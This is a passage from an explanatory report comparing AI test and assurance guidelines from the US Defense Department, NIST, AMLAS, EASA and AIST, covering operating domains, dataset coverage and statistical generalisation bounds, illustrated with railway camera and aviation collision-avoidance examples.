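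At the level of the model, the department asks teams to evaluate both the datasets and the models trained on them. One of the methods it presents is the confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer separately. Recall the obstruction detector whose alarms were mostly false at a crossing where one image in a thousand shows an obstruction. For 100,000 images there, the matrix contains:

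- 90 obstructions that the detector caught
- 10 obstructions that it missed
- 999 false alarms
- 98,901 clear images that it labelled correctly

The overall accuracy of 99% does not show the 10 missed obstructions, which might be the only number a train driver cares about, or the 999 false alarms, which the signallers would notice.

The department also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has some property, as a complement to physical testing. This advice conflicts less than it appears to with NIST's view that formal verification is generally unachievable for large models, because the methods only supplement testing and some useful properties are much narrower than "the model is correct". An engineer might be able to prove that a small network gives the same answer for every slight change in the brightness of one image, but proving that it recognises every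 person on the track would require a specification that nobody can write.

Test teams have to find out how the learned component works with the rest of the system. The department asks them to look for emergent behaviour, which appears only when the parts operate together. It sees no special difficulty in carrying specifications and behaviour over from a component to the system when the software is rule-based. For example, a drone with a learned component may have a camera that recognises vehicles well and navigation software that follows roads well, but still circle endlessly when a vehicle leaves the road, because neither part's tests covered that combination. The guidebook also includes a design for runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the system during use and can hand control to a simpler, trusted component.

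The human operator is the third subject of the tests. The department wants teams to measure whether operators have calibrated trust, meaning they rely on the system about as much as its performance deserves. Operators will miss mistakes if they trust the system too much and waste time checking correct answers if they trust it too little. Teams should also examine how people and machines share tasks, and compare this with the concept of employment, the military's plan for using the system. If the plan assumes one person can supervise six drones but trials show the practical limit is two, either the plan or the design has to change.

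The department asks testers to join a project from the beginning, when findings are much cheaper to act on, and to help the people who write the requirements. A test team can't measure whether a system meets a requirement such as "the system shall identify vehicles reliably". The testers can ask which vehicles, at what distance and how often, and they can check whether the programme could afford the necessary tests. The department also wants testing to be continuous and to include systems already in service, instead of being a series of separate events before each decision.

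In this first release of the guidebook, the department left the testing of generative AI for later editions, along with more detail on testers' role in safety engineering and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by making a sequence of choices towards a goal. A team buying a chatbot in 2026 would therefore need other guidance as well.

### Coverage and pass marks

The table compares the guidebook and AMLAS with NIST's two TEVV documents, which share a column because both help an organisation plan its own tests.

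| Subject | NIST's TEVV-Athlon and outline | AMLAS | Department of Defense guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The organisation states its own objectives | Control of the component's part in system hazards | Military needs, expressed as testable requirements |
| Data | The outline warns that training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review | Data requirements, production and validation form a stage of their own | Testers evaluate the datasets as well as the models |
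| Model | No prescribed test methods | Testing during development, then verification against safety requirements | Performance measures, formal methods and ways to look inside a model |
| System | The outline warns against judging a system by its model alone | Integration tests for the component, with the wider safety process left to other standards | Tests of the whole system, including emergent behaviour |
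| Human use | The outline suggests surveys, interviews and other methods from social science | Developers consider supervisors and users when setting requirements | Tests of trust, teamwork between people and machines, and the plan for use |
| Operation | Repeated or continuous evaluation where the objectives need it | The stages end with deployment | Continuous validation of systems in service |
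| Documentation | Results, with their uncertainty and the reasons for the evaluators' choices | A safety case, with an argument from each stage | Evidence for engineering and purchasing decisions |
| Pass criteria | The organisation chooses them | The system's safety engineers supply them | They come from the requirements for each system |

All of these documents tie a test to a stated use, so none of them treats a high score as proof that a model is good in general. They also separate the model from the system around it. They differ in emphasis. AMLAS gives developers the clearest steps for getting from a hazard to evidence, but it doesn't explain how to test signallers or pilots. The Department of Defense guidance has much more on operators and on working with the people who buy a system. NIST covers the widest range of AI, from simple statistical models to agents (systems that carry out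 tasks over several steps), but gives the least instruction about which tests to run.

The last row matters a lot in practice because none of the guidelines gives a figure, such as 95% accuracy, that would make a system acceptable everywhere. Hawkins and colleagues come closest to making a pass mark compulsory, because a developer can't complete the first stage without safety requirements from the wider system. But a developer could be given weak requirements and honestly meet them. TEVV-Athlon lets the organisation that wants to use or sell the system choose both the objective and the measure.

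### Could a tester choose easy tests?

That freedom leads to an obvious objection. Recall the crossing camera that is 98% accurate by day and 80% accurate by night, and suppose its contract requires 95%. If *d* is the share of daytime images in the test, the measured accuracy is

98% × *d* + 80% × (1 − *d*)

This reaches 95% when *d* is about 0.833. A supplier whose test set is 84% daytime images will therefore pass with 95.1%, even though only 40% of the images at the crossing are taken in daytime and the accuracy there is 87.2%. The supplier can do this without falsifying anything if it is allowed to choose the mix and the customer doesn't ask about it.

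Outside testers are only a partial remedy. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that independent evaluators of the leading AI companies work without a uniform set of rules, have less power than the companies they assess and face potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator who depends on a company for access or future work may hesitate to insist on an awkward test. Industry also has some reason to like flexibility. TechNet's *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025), from a trade group whose members include many leading AI developers, welcomed NIST's plan for an overarching framework and said the group's members already use "industry-approved and science-backed" test methods. A standard that prescribes no methods would let them keep using their own, so TechNet's approval is weak evidence that the plan is good.

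The usual reply is that a fixed test would fit few of the systems people want to assess. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents TEVV-Athlon as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This seems right but incomplete. No single set of questions could assess a crossing camera, a cancer screening system and a chatbot for benefit claims. Even cameras at two different crossings may need different test images. If a regulator fixed the test at half daytime and half night-time images, the camera would score 89%, which would overstate how well it works on the freight line and understate how well it works at a crossing that closes at dusk.

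Fixed tests can also become easy once developers know what is in them. In the TEVV-Athlon draft, NIST discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. According to Marks, NIST warns that tuning a system for a benchmark may reveal little about how it will perform in the real world, and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation. Marks considers the framework's flexibility part of its value, and worries most that compliance departments will turn it into another checklist.

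NIST does use fixed test data when it aims to compare models. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme from July 2026 in which NIST withholds the test data from developers so that they can't train their models on it. The programme started with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Experts can submit datasets from their own fields, so a fixed test can sometimes be quite close to a real use. Hidden data would stop developers from preparing for the exact questions, but somebody still has to decide whether a score is good enough for a particular job. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* explains that NIST's evaluation programmes can inform such decisions, but that NIST does not define thresholds or choose metrics for outside evaluators.

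So the reply is a good objection to a universal test, but it doesn't show that a supplier should be free to choose its own. Testers can adapt the content of a test to each use while following firm rules about how they justify it. Under AMLAS's rules, the crossing's safety case would have to describe the environment, and a reviewer who read there that most trains run after dark could ask why 84% of the test images show daylight. NIST's outline would have evaluators report what they could not measure, how far the results generalise and why they preferred one objective to another. It also lists assessor independence among the things an organisation should ensure.

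These rules help only if somebody reads the documents and can refuse the system. A railway operator could write the 40% daytime share into the contract before seeing any results, which would make it hard for the supplier to choose a mix of day and night tests that raises the score. If the operator looked only at the score before accepting the supplier's report, the same rules would apply, but it would discover the night-time errors only once the barriers were in use.

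## How do the guidelines define operating conditions and check that the data cover them?

EASA, the joint aviation committee and AIST all want developers to state the conditions the system will meet and then show that the training and test data cover them. This is their first defence against distribution shift. If nobody has written those conditions down, a supplier can test the system on an easy mix of images without anyone noticing. But if the railway operator has recorded that 60% of the images at its crossing are taken at night, a test set with 16% night images fails the check before anybody runs the model.

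### Learning assurance

Reviewers check ordinary aircraft software for mistakes by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, which they can't do with a neural network. In 2021 EASA wrote that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

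EASA addressed this with learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from helicopter and avionics companies, gives the full definition. Developers plan and carry out systematic actions to find and correct errors in the learning process until they can justify adequate confidence that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises well enough and is robust. Under this definition, a gap in the data is a development error, much like a bug in code. If the training images contain no fog, the developers should find and fix the gap before the component enters service.

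Aerospace engineers often draw development as a V, going down from the system's requirements to the detailed design and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for managing the data, training the model and checking the result, and calls the combination the W-shaped process. For now, EASA sets the same limits on models and functions as the first issue of ED-324.

### Conditions for the system and for the learned component

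EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions in which the whole system has to work, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions for the learned component only. Carmakers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, so the abbreviation can mean different things in car and aircraft documents.

Suppose the railway operator also wants a camera in the driver's cab that reads the signals beside the track. The OD might list the train's speed, the weather, the time of day and the distance from which the system must read a signal. EASA treats the OD as part of the concept of operations, which describes the system from its users' point of view, so a driver should be able to understand the OD.

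The ODD needs details that drivers don't think about, such as image brightness and camera angle. Distance matters to the learned component mainly because it changes the size of the signal in the image. A lamp 20 centimetres across might be 10 pixels wide at 100 metres but only 2 pixels wide at 500. On a camera with half the resolution, it would be 5 pixels wide at 100 metres and 1 pixel wide at 500. The two cameras therefore have different ODDs even though the OD is the same.

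The ODD also has to describe how often each value occurs. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, link this to the need for data to have the same distribution in development and in use. A range such as "0 to 500 metres" doesn't guarantee the same distribution, because two datasets can both cover the range while one consists mostly of close signals.

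An ODD can be narrower than the OD, since some system-level conditions do not affect the learned component. It can also be wider. For example, developers might train the cab camera on signals 600 metres away so that it works more steadily at 500. EASA asks developers to trace each ODD parameter back to the corresponding OD parameter, if there is one. A reviewer can then start from "fog" in the operator's description and trace it to image contrast and the foggy images in the dataset.

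### What developers have to show about the data

A dataset is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if it matches the conditions of use in kind and frequency. A set with 5,000 images of clear days and one image of each other condition might be complete in a very weak sense, but it would be representative only of a railway where the weather is almost always clear.

EASA expects developers to write down requirements for the quality of their data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and then verify the data against them. Developers also have to measure performance on independent datasets that reflect the operating conditions. EASA describes Issue 2 of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. The paper does not prescribe tools or methods for meeting the objectives, and the MLEAP project looked for some.

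NPA 2025-07 would put requirements of this kind into EASA's rules. EASA is responding to the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, in which Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* highlights data governance in the proposal, along with transparency and human oversight.

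The specifications will probably keep the main ideas of the concept paper, which EASA intended as a basis for its rulemaking. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works within its "declared operational domain", and for controls on how developers collect, select and label data and ensure that the data are representative. The conference paper gives no general figure for how much data is enough.

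The ED-324/ARP6983 draft groups the models with the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent", which developers treat as one unit for assurance. The processing matters because a program that shrinks each image before it reaches the model can erase a distant signal, however good the model is.

Under the draft, developers write requirements for the constituent, manage the data, and design and train the model. They validate the requirements by checking that these are correct, complete and suitable for the intended use. They also verify the datasets and the trained model. For the cab camera, developers would validate the requirements by checking whether 500 metres is far enough for a train to stop, and verify the dataset by checking whether it contains the 500-metre images the requirements specify. Developers must then show that the model still performs as it did in training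 after moving it to the aircraft's own computer, which is usually much less powerful.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and provide evidence for each. One is data completeness, meaning that the data cover the domain of valid input values. Another is the model's behaviour, including on inputs from outside the ODD. The concern seems reasonable, because a team can follow every step for managing data and still miss a kind of weather, although the process does make it easier to find out how the team missed it.

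### From quality in use to the dataset

AIST approaches the same problem by linking three kinds of quality. Quality in use is what people need from the whole product, for example that trains stop at red signals. From this, the developers derive the external qualities that the learned component must provide, which AIST lists as safety, AI performance, fairness, privacy and AI security. For the cab camera, safety might mean very rarely mistaking red for green, and performance might mean the share of all signals it reads correctly.

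Developers can't add safety to a model directly, so AIST connects the external qualities to nine internal qualities that they can work on while they build it. They first identify what the learned component has to do and choose the level of each external quality that it needs. They then work out the levels for the internal qualities. Four of these deal with operating conditions and the data that cover them:

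- **Sufficiency of problem domain analysis:** Have the developers found the features of the situation that matter, such as weather and distance?
- **Sufficiency of data design:** Have they decided which cases to distinguish, for instance by treating fog at night as a case of its own?
- **Coverage of datasets:** Do they have enough varied data for each case? A hundred images of one signal on one foggy night would be poor coverage.
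- **Uniformity of datasets:** Do the cases occur in the data about as often as they do in use? The English name is a little misleading, because "uniform" could suggest equal numbers of each case.

Separating these qualities helps a reviewer find the cause of a failure. If the camera fails in snow, the developers may never have thought of snow, may have thought of it without making snow at night a separate case, or may have defined that case but collected only three images of it. More images would fix the last problem, but the others need a new analysis or a new data design.

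### 108 combinations

Suppose the analysis for the cab camera produces three times of day, four kinds of weather, three distances and three signal states. Together they make

3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations

Software testers often reduce such a list by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. At least one test then has fog at night, at least one has a distant red signal, and so on. This takes at least 12 tests, because weather and time of day alone make 4 × 3 = 12 pairs and each test can contain only one of them. In this case 12 are also enough:

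| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Near, red | Middle, green | Far, yellow |
| Rain | Middle, yellow | Far, red | Near, green |
| Fog | Far, green | Near, yellow | Middle, red |
| Snow | Near, yellow | Middle, green | Far, red |

Each signal state appears at every distance, in every kind of weather and at every time of day. But the table leaves out 96 of the 108 combinations, including a distant red signal in fog at night, when the driver may most need help. Covering every set of three values would take 36 tests and still leave out two thirds of the combinations.

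Testing a learned model also takes many images for each of the 12 cases, because a correct answer on one foggy image is only weak evidence that the model will be right on the next. With 100 images per case, the 12 cases need 1,200 images and all 108 need 10,800.

Combining the signal state, which the camera has to identify, with conditions such as the weather helps keep the model from using those conditions to predict the signal. If all the night images in the training data show red signals, the model can score well by learning that darkness means red. The developers might not notice until the model is in service and calls a green signal red at night.

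### Rare cases and real frequencies

Coverage and uniformity can conflict. Suppose a distant red signal in fog at night occurs once in every 2,000 images that the camera takes. In a random sample of 10,000 images, there will be about five. If the model misreads one in five such images, it still has a chance of

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

of getting all five right, so the test could easily miss a serious weakness. The developers would need a random sample of about 200,000 images to expect 100 examples.

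They could instead collect the same number of images for each combination, which gives about 93 of each in a dataset of 10,000. That is enough to reveal the weakness, but the rare combination now has more than 18 times its real share, so the overall score no longer reflects accuracy in normal service. Suppose eight combinations are this rare, and the model is 80% accurate on them and 99% accurate on the other 100. It would score 97.6% on the balanced dataset and 98.9% in service, so its error rate in the test would be more than twice its real one.

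The balance also affects training. If red signals make up a third of the training images but a much smaller share of the signals on the line, the model may call an unclear lamp red too often. The operator might accept more false reds, which delay trains, to avoid false greens, which can cause collisions. But someone should choose this trade-off deliberately rather than let it result from how the developers collected the images.

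A dataset of 10,000 images can't contain 93 examples of this combination and also match its real frequency. The developers can keep a random sample to estimate the error rate in service and add a separate collection to check each rare case. They can also reweight the balanced scores, as with day and night at the crossing, but the weights have to come from records of actual train journeys.

Which property matters more depends on the claim. A claim about average accuracy needs the right frequencies, while a claim that the camera is safe in every listed condition needs enough examples of each one. For aviation, Werner and colleagues expect developers to combine real measurements with simulated data, since some rare situations are too dangerous to create on purpose. Simulated fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect a model, so developers have to check the simulation too.

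### Deriving an ODD for collision avoidance

EASA doesn't explain how developers should derive the ODD's parameters from a description of the system. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed a method and tried it on PYCASX, a research program that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions and advises how to avoid them. PYCASX is modeled on ACAS X, an existing family of collision-avoidance systems that look up advice in tables. These tables are hard to fit into the memory of certified aircraft computers, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One learned component advises on climbing and descending, and another on turning.

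The method begins with the concept of operations, including scenarios in which the system is outside its proper conditions. The developers then write the OD as a table. Each row lists a condition, its range and unit, and whether the OD includes or excludes it. For PYCASX, the table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and speeds up to 600 knots, and excludes adverse weather. Next, the developers break the system into functions and mark the ones that depend on machine learning.

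To write the ODD for each learned component, they check which rows of the OD affect that component. They convert those conditions into the form in which the component receives them, and add the sensors' characteristics. They also look for further factors in standards and existing datasets. Finally, they consider how the ODD influences the model's inputs and design.

The conversion can change a condition completely. The component that advises on climbing needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes, not the altitudes themselves. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the component considers encounters up to 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft moving towards each other's altitude at full rate close 10,000 feet in that time, so the ODD covers differences from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The maximum distance in the ODD for the component that advises on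 turning follows from the same reasoning. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 600 knots each close 20 nautical miles, or about 122,000 feet, in a minute. A reviewer can check both figures against the system's limits and see what data the developers need.

The MLEAP project had written an ODD with six attributes for a similar collision-avoidance system. Werner and colleagues count 16 in their ODD for turning (the table has 18 rows), including all six from MLEAP. One addition is the type of aircraft. Without it, developers could include helicopters in a dataset for a system that will only meet aeroplanes. Another is how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. Each extra attribute has to be covered with data, but these additions seem justified.

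The example also makes two convenient assumptions. Werner and colleagues follow earlier research in setting the pilot's reaction time to zero, and they assume that GPS positions contain no error. When two aircraft are closing at 10,000 feet per minute, a pilot who takes five seconds to react loses about 830 feet of separation. The ODD does have a row for reaction time, so a reviewer can see that it was set to zero and object.

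The gaps in the distribution column are more serious. Werner and colleagues filled it in only for attributes with a single fixed value, and left the rest until developers have collected the data. If developers then copy the distributions from their own dataset, the dataset will match them automatically, so the comparison can't show that the data are representative. Developers would need an independent source, such as records of real air traffic. Werner and colleagues also found EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may base an ODD on the data they have collected.

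The table also can't express conditions that depend on each other. Filling it in amounts to a promise that the system will work in every combination of the included values. With four rows for the cab camera, that promise would apply to all 108 combinations, even if the operator never runs trains in snow at night.

Werner and colleagues judged that they fully met eight of the 11 requirements they took from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. This is decent evidence that the method is workable, but they tested it on one system whose inputs are already well understood. It isn't clear that another team would arrive at the same list for a camera.

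### Conditions nobody listed

All these checks compare the data with a list of conditions, and the list may omit an important one. Suppose nobody who worked on the cab camera thought about low sun behind a signal, which can make the lamp almost invisible. The developers could collect 100 images of each of the 108 combinations and pass every check without any images of glare.

When developers leave an attribute out of the OD table in Werner and colleagues' format, they are assuming that it doesn't affect the system. Werner and colleagues say that developers must validate these assumptions, and that an OD is complete only when it includes every safety-relevant attribute. But it's hard to prove that an OD includes them all.

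The guidelines usually have people search for omissions in several ways. EASA expects subject experts to review the ODD parameters for correctness and completeness. Werner and colleagues would also have them compare the list with industry standards and with datasets that the developers did not use to write it. They suggest following the signal from its source to the sensor and noting everything that could affect it on the way. For the cab camera, an engineer would follow the light from the lamp through the air, the windscreen and the lens, and would probably think of glare. EASA also suggests that aviation authorities ask what a system should *not* be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases.

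These searches should catch many omissions, but experts who have worked on the same kind of system may overlook the same things. Random samples from real operation can help because a condition can appear in them without anyone having named it. If glare affects one image in 200, a random sample of 10,000 images contains about 50 examples, and anyone reviewing the model's errors would see its failures on them. A dataset staged to fill the 108 combinations might contain none. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a sample with real frequencies even when safety depends mainly on rare cases. It won't help much with a condition that occurs once in 100,000 images, since about nine in ten samples of this size would not include it.

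AIST and EASA also expect developers to keep checking a system in use, which gives them another chance to find what they missed. But a monitor that checks whether conditions are inside the ODD can only check the parameters in the ODD, as Werner and colleagues point out about the attributes missing from MLEAP's list. If glare isn't on the list, the omission can weaken the data, the tests and the monitor. The consequences could be worse in the more automated operations that EASA (2026) added in the proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, where the human user may not be present to notice a problem.

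A supplier might also leave out a difficult condition on purpose. If it openly excludes snow, it needs no snow images, but under Werner and colleagues' format the operator must switch the system off when it snows. That makes the product less useful, which gives the supplier a reason not to exclude too much. Leaving snow off the list has no such drawback at first, because the format treats an unlisted condition as harmless. A reviewer should therefore worry more about conditions missing from the table than about those marked "exclude".

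## What supports a claim that test results will hold on new inputs?

Even if the developers of the cab camera have listed the right conditions and collected images of all of them, they have only a sample of what the camera will see. They want to claim that it will do about as well on everything else. EASA's learning assurance has an objective for this claim, under which applicants are to provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees", according to *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project. In practice, that means a number for how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the ones the developers checked.

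Statistics can estimate how well test results will hold on new inputs, and mathematical proof can provide stronger support for inputs very close to a known one. Both depend on assumptions that may no longer hold if conditions change.

### What a test sample can prove

Hoeffding's inequality is a result in probability theory that limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. Let *ê* be the share of *n* independent test cases that a model gets wrong, and *e* its true error rate on inputs from the same source. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

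|*e* − *ê*| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is

√( ln 40 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.0136

or 1.36 percentage points. If the cab camera misreads 2% of 10,000 signals, its true error rate is probably between 0.64% and 3.36%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

The crossing detector's margin was only about 0.4 points with the same number of images. That calculation relied on an approximation and on the detector's low error rate, since results vary less when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate and any sample size, so its margin must be wide enough for error rates near 50%, where results vary most. Neither calculation depends on how complicated the model is, so a network with a billion parameters needs no more test images than one with a hundred.

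A margin of a point or so is useless for a failure that should almost never happen, such as reading a red signal as green. Suppose the operator wants the rate of that failure to be below 1 in 10,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* red signals in a row without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

*n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

so the developers need about 30,000 failure-free cases to make the claim at 95% confidence. If they plan the test to allow one failure, they need about 47,400. For a rate below one in a billion, they would need about three billion cases without a failure, which nobody is going to label.

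The cases also have to be independent. A camera that records 25 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in 20 minutes, but the train may pass only 15 signals, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA response to EASA's draft, describes this problem in NASA's video data. When frames taken close together end up in both the training set and the test set, the classifier has been trained on near copies of the test images, and its score is much too high. NASA's researchers put whole blocks of video into one set or the other and discarded the edges of the test blocks.

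### The studies by EASA and Daedalean

EASA began working on guarantees of this kind in its first project with Daedalean, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020. They asked whether developers could guarantee the performance of neural networks in safety-critical systems, and whether existing aviation guidance would still apply. They examined both questions for a system that helps pilots land by analysing camera images, and developed the W-shaped process through this work. They published 104 pages of their 135-page report. EASA called the report a first major step towards defining learning assurance, but acknowledged that it relied on certain assumptions and a single use case.

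The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a camera system that looks for other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) moves from the theory of guarantees to what could invalidate them in practice. For example, engineers may have to simplify the trained model to run it on the aircraft's computer, and the simplified version can give different answers. If it disagrees with the original on 0.5% of images, its error rate could be up to half a percentage point higher, so the developers have to add that to their margin or test the new version from scratch.

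Reusing the test set can also invalidate the guarantee, so Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on it only under careful control. With 20 candidate models, one may do well partly by luck. To cover all 20 at once with 95% confidence, the developers can replace ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality with ln(40/δ), which modestly widens the margin for 10,000 images, from 1.36 to 1.83 points. This correction applies only if they chose the 20 models without looking at the test results. Developers who keep adjusting one model until it passes are using the test set as training data, and they need fresh images before they can claim that the model's results will hold on new inputs.

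According to Cima and colleagues, no guarantee is possible unless the inputs in use fit the distribution that the developers identified from the requirements. The studies therefore support the claim that the camera will perform as tested for as long as its inputs resemble the test data.

### MLEAP's attempt to calculate guarantees

MLEAP began in May 2022 with a budget of €1,457,400, according to EASA. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, describe three use cases:

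- **Speech recognition for air traffic control:** The system transcribes controllers' instructions, and the target was to get no more than 10% of words wrong whatever the noise, accent or speed.
- **Aircraft inspection:** The system finds dents and lightning damage in photographs, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- **Collision avoidance for drones:** A neural network has to reproduce the tables of advice in ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft.

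A system can meet targets like these and still fail often or miss a whole type of case. If one word in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, only about 35% of ten-word instructions are entirely correct. Galibert and colleagues also ask how the errors are distributed in a system with 95% accuracy. If lightning strikes caused 5% of the damage on the aircraft, an inspection system could miss all of it and still find 95% of the damage.

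For generalisation, the consortium concentrated on bounds that developers can calculate from the model and its training data. Such a bound could help developers decide how large a network to build before any testing. But it is much harder to obtain than a margin of error on a test score. Training selects a model because it fits the training images, so the bound has to cover every model that might have been selected.

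A crude calculation shows how large the margin can become. The smallest network in MLEAP's first experiment has 567,434 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of about 18 million possible networks. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once, with 60,000 training images, gives a margin of about 10.2, or 1,020 percentage points, between the error rate on training images and the higher rate possible on new ones. Researchers call this bound vacuous because two error rates can never differ by more than 100 points.

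The consortium selected 13 more refined bounds, which use properties such as the size of the network's weights or how much the result changes when developers replace some of the training data. It first tried them on FashionMNIST, a public set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It compared six networks, three convolutional (which scan an image with small filters) and three fully connected.

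The bounds limit the gap in average loss between the training data and new data. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. A network that gives all ten classes an equal chance has a loss of 2.3, and a loss of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of about 30% for the right one. Before training, the calculated bounds ranged from 1.8 to 62,218. After training, the consortium could replace cautious assumptions with measured values, and it obtained nine bounds for each network:

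| Network | Parameters | Tightest bound | Loosest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 1,502,650 | 1.62 | 14.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 1,226,090 | 1.54 | 21 |
| Convolutional 3 | 8,312,914 | 1.59 | 101 |
| Fully connected 1 | 567,434 | 1.2 | 11 |
| Fully connected 2 | 22,474,890 | 1.67 | 147 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3,644,634 | 1.6 | 20.3 |

The consortium measured a gap of at most 0.4 on properly trained networks. Even the tightest bound in the table is three times that, so a network could be within it, do well in training and still do poorly on new pictures. The bounds were also an unreliable guide to design. Before training, most of them favoured networks with few parameters, including the first fully connected network. But when the consortium tuned the fully connected networks on separate validation data, the third, which has more than six times as many parameters as the first,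 looked more likely to do well on new pictures.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in one of EASA's objectives, under which developers verify that the error they measure on test data stays within the calculated bound. A looser bound makes this objective easier to meet. A measured gap of 0.4 is well within a bound of 11, so the developers would meet the objective, but EASA concedes in its report that the result gives no confidence that performance on new data will be similar.

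For the aviation systems, Galibert and colleagues found that some bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep ones, which camera systems usually need. For a finished model, a plain test seems to be better evidence. With FashionMNIST's 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts a network's true error rate within 1.36 percentage points of the measured rate, provided that the developers didn't use those images to choose the network.

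Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with simulation, statistical tests, error analysis and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, the system gives a set of possible answers, such as "red or yellow", and developers adjust the size of the sets so that, say, 95% of them contain the right answer. The usual form of this guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the data used to adjust the sets.

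### When use differs from the test

As before, let P be the distribution behind the test data and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(*A*) − Q(*A*)|, over all events *A*

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. "The model gives a wrong answer" is one of these events, so its probability can't differ between test and use by more than the distance. It follows that, with the same 95% confidence as before,

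error in use ≤ measured error + sampling margin + TV(P, Q)

A distance of 0.05 may therefore add five points to the error. For the cab camera with a measured error of 2% on 10,000 images, the limit becomes 2 + 1.36 + 5 = 8.36%. A million test images would shrink the sampling margin to 0.14 points but would not reduce the five points added by the distance.

The real increase is often much smaller than this limit. At the level crossing, daytime images made up 90% of the test but 40% of the images in use, so the distance was at least 0.5. The error rose by only nine points. It would have risen by 50 points only if the detector were always right by day and always wrong by night. The limit has to allow for this case because the distance does not show where the model is weak.

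The distance is also very hard to measure for images. Two samples of 10,000 photographs from the same camera will probably share no identical image, so counting matches would suggest a distance of 1. Developers can instead compare recorded conditions, such as the time of day, but this ignores all other differences between the samples. If the share of night images differs by 0.05, the full distance is at least 0.05 and could be far larger. The comparison therefore gives developers a minimum for the distance, but they need a maximum for the guarantee.

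Galibert and colleagues drew on over 80 references to identify more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and tested both academic methods and commercial tools. Some methods measure how varied the images in each class are. A class with little variety may need more images, but the measurement can't identify what is missing, such as images of snow. None of the tools could isolate even a few of the factors, and the experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. The consortium still found the work encouraging because it dismissed few methods and most produced results that an expert could interpret. But it explained that progress is difficult because developers can't estimate representativeness objectively without knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever they are trying to observe.

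### Correcting for a known difference

Where developers do know how P and Q differ, they can use importance weighting. They give each test case a weight

*w*(*x*) = Q(*x*) / P(*x*)

which is how many times more common that input is in use than in the test. They then multiply each error by its weight and take the average. At the crossing, each daytime image gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each night image a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. With errors of 2% by day and 20% by night, the estimated error in use is

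0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × 2% + 0.1 × 6 × 20% = 12.8%

This agrees with the 87.2% accuracy found earlier. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the 1,000 night images now determine most of the result. The sampling margin grows from about 0.4 points to 1.5. In a more extreme case, a condition might appear in only one of 10,000 test images but in 5% of the images in use. That image would get a weight of 500, and the estimated error would change by five points depending on whether the model got it right.

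If an input never appears in the test, P(*x*) is zero and its weight can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. Suppose snow appears in 2% of the images in use and in none of the test images. Snow then contributes between zero and two percentage points to the overall error rate, which may be acceptable as an average. But a driver in a snowstorm wants to know how well the camera reads signals in snow, and the test provides no evidence about that.

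Importance weighting also assumes that the right answer to each input is the same in the test set and at the crossing. If the railway changes its rule on maintenance trolleys, the test labels for trolleys will be wrong, and weighting won't correct them. Developers who weight only by time of day also assume that nights at this crossing resemble nights in the test set. That could be false if the crossing has no street lighting.

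### Proofs about small regions

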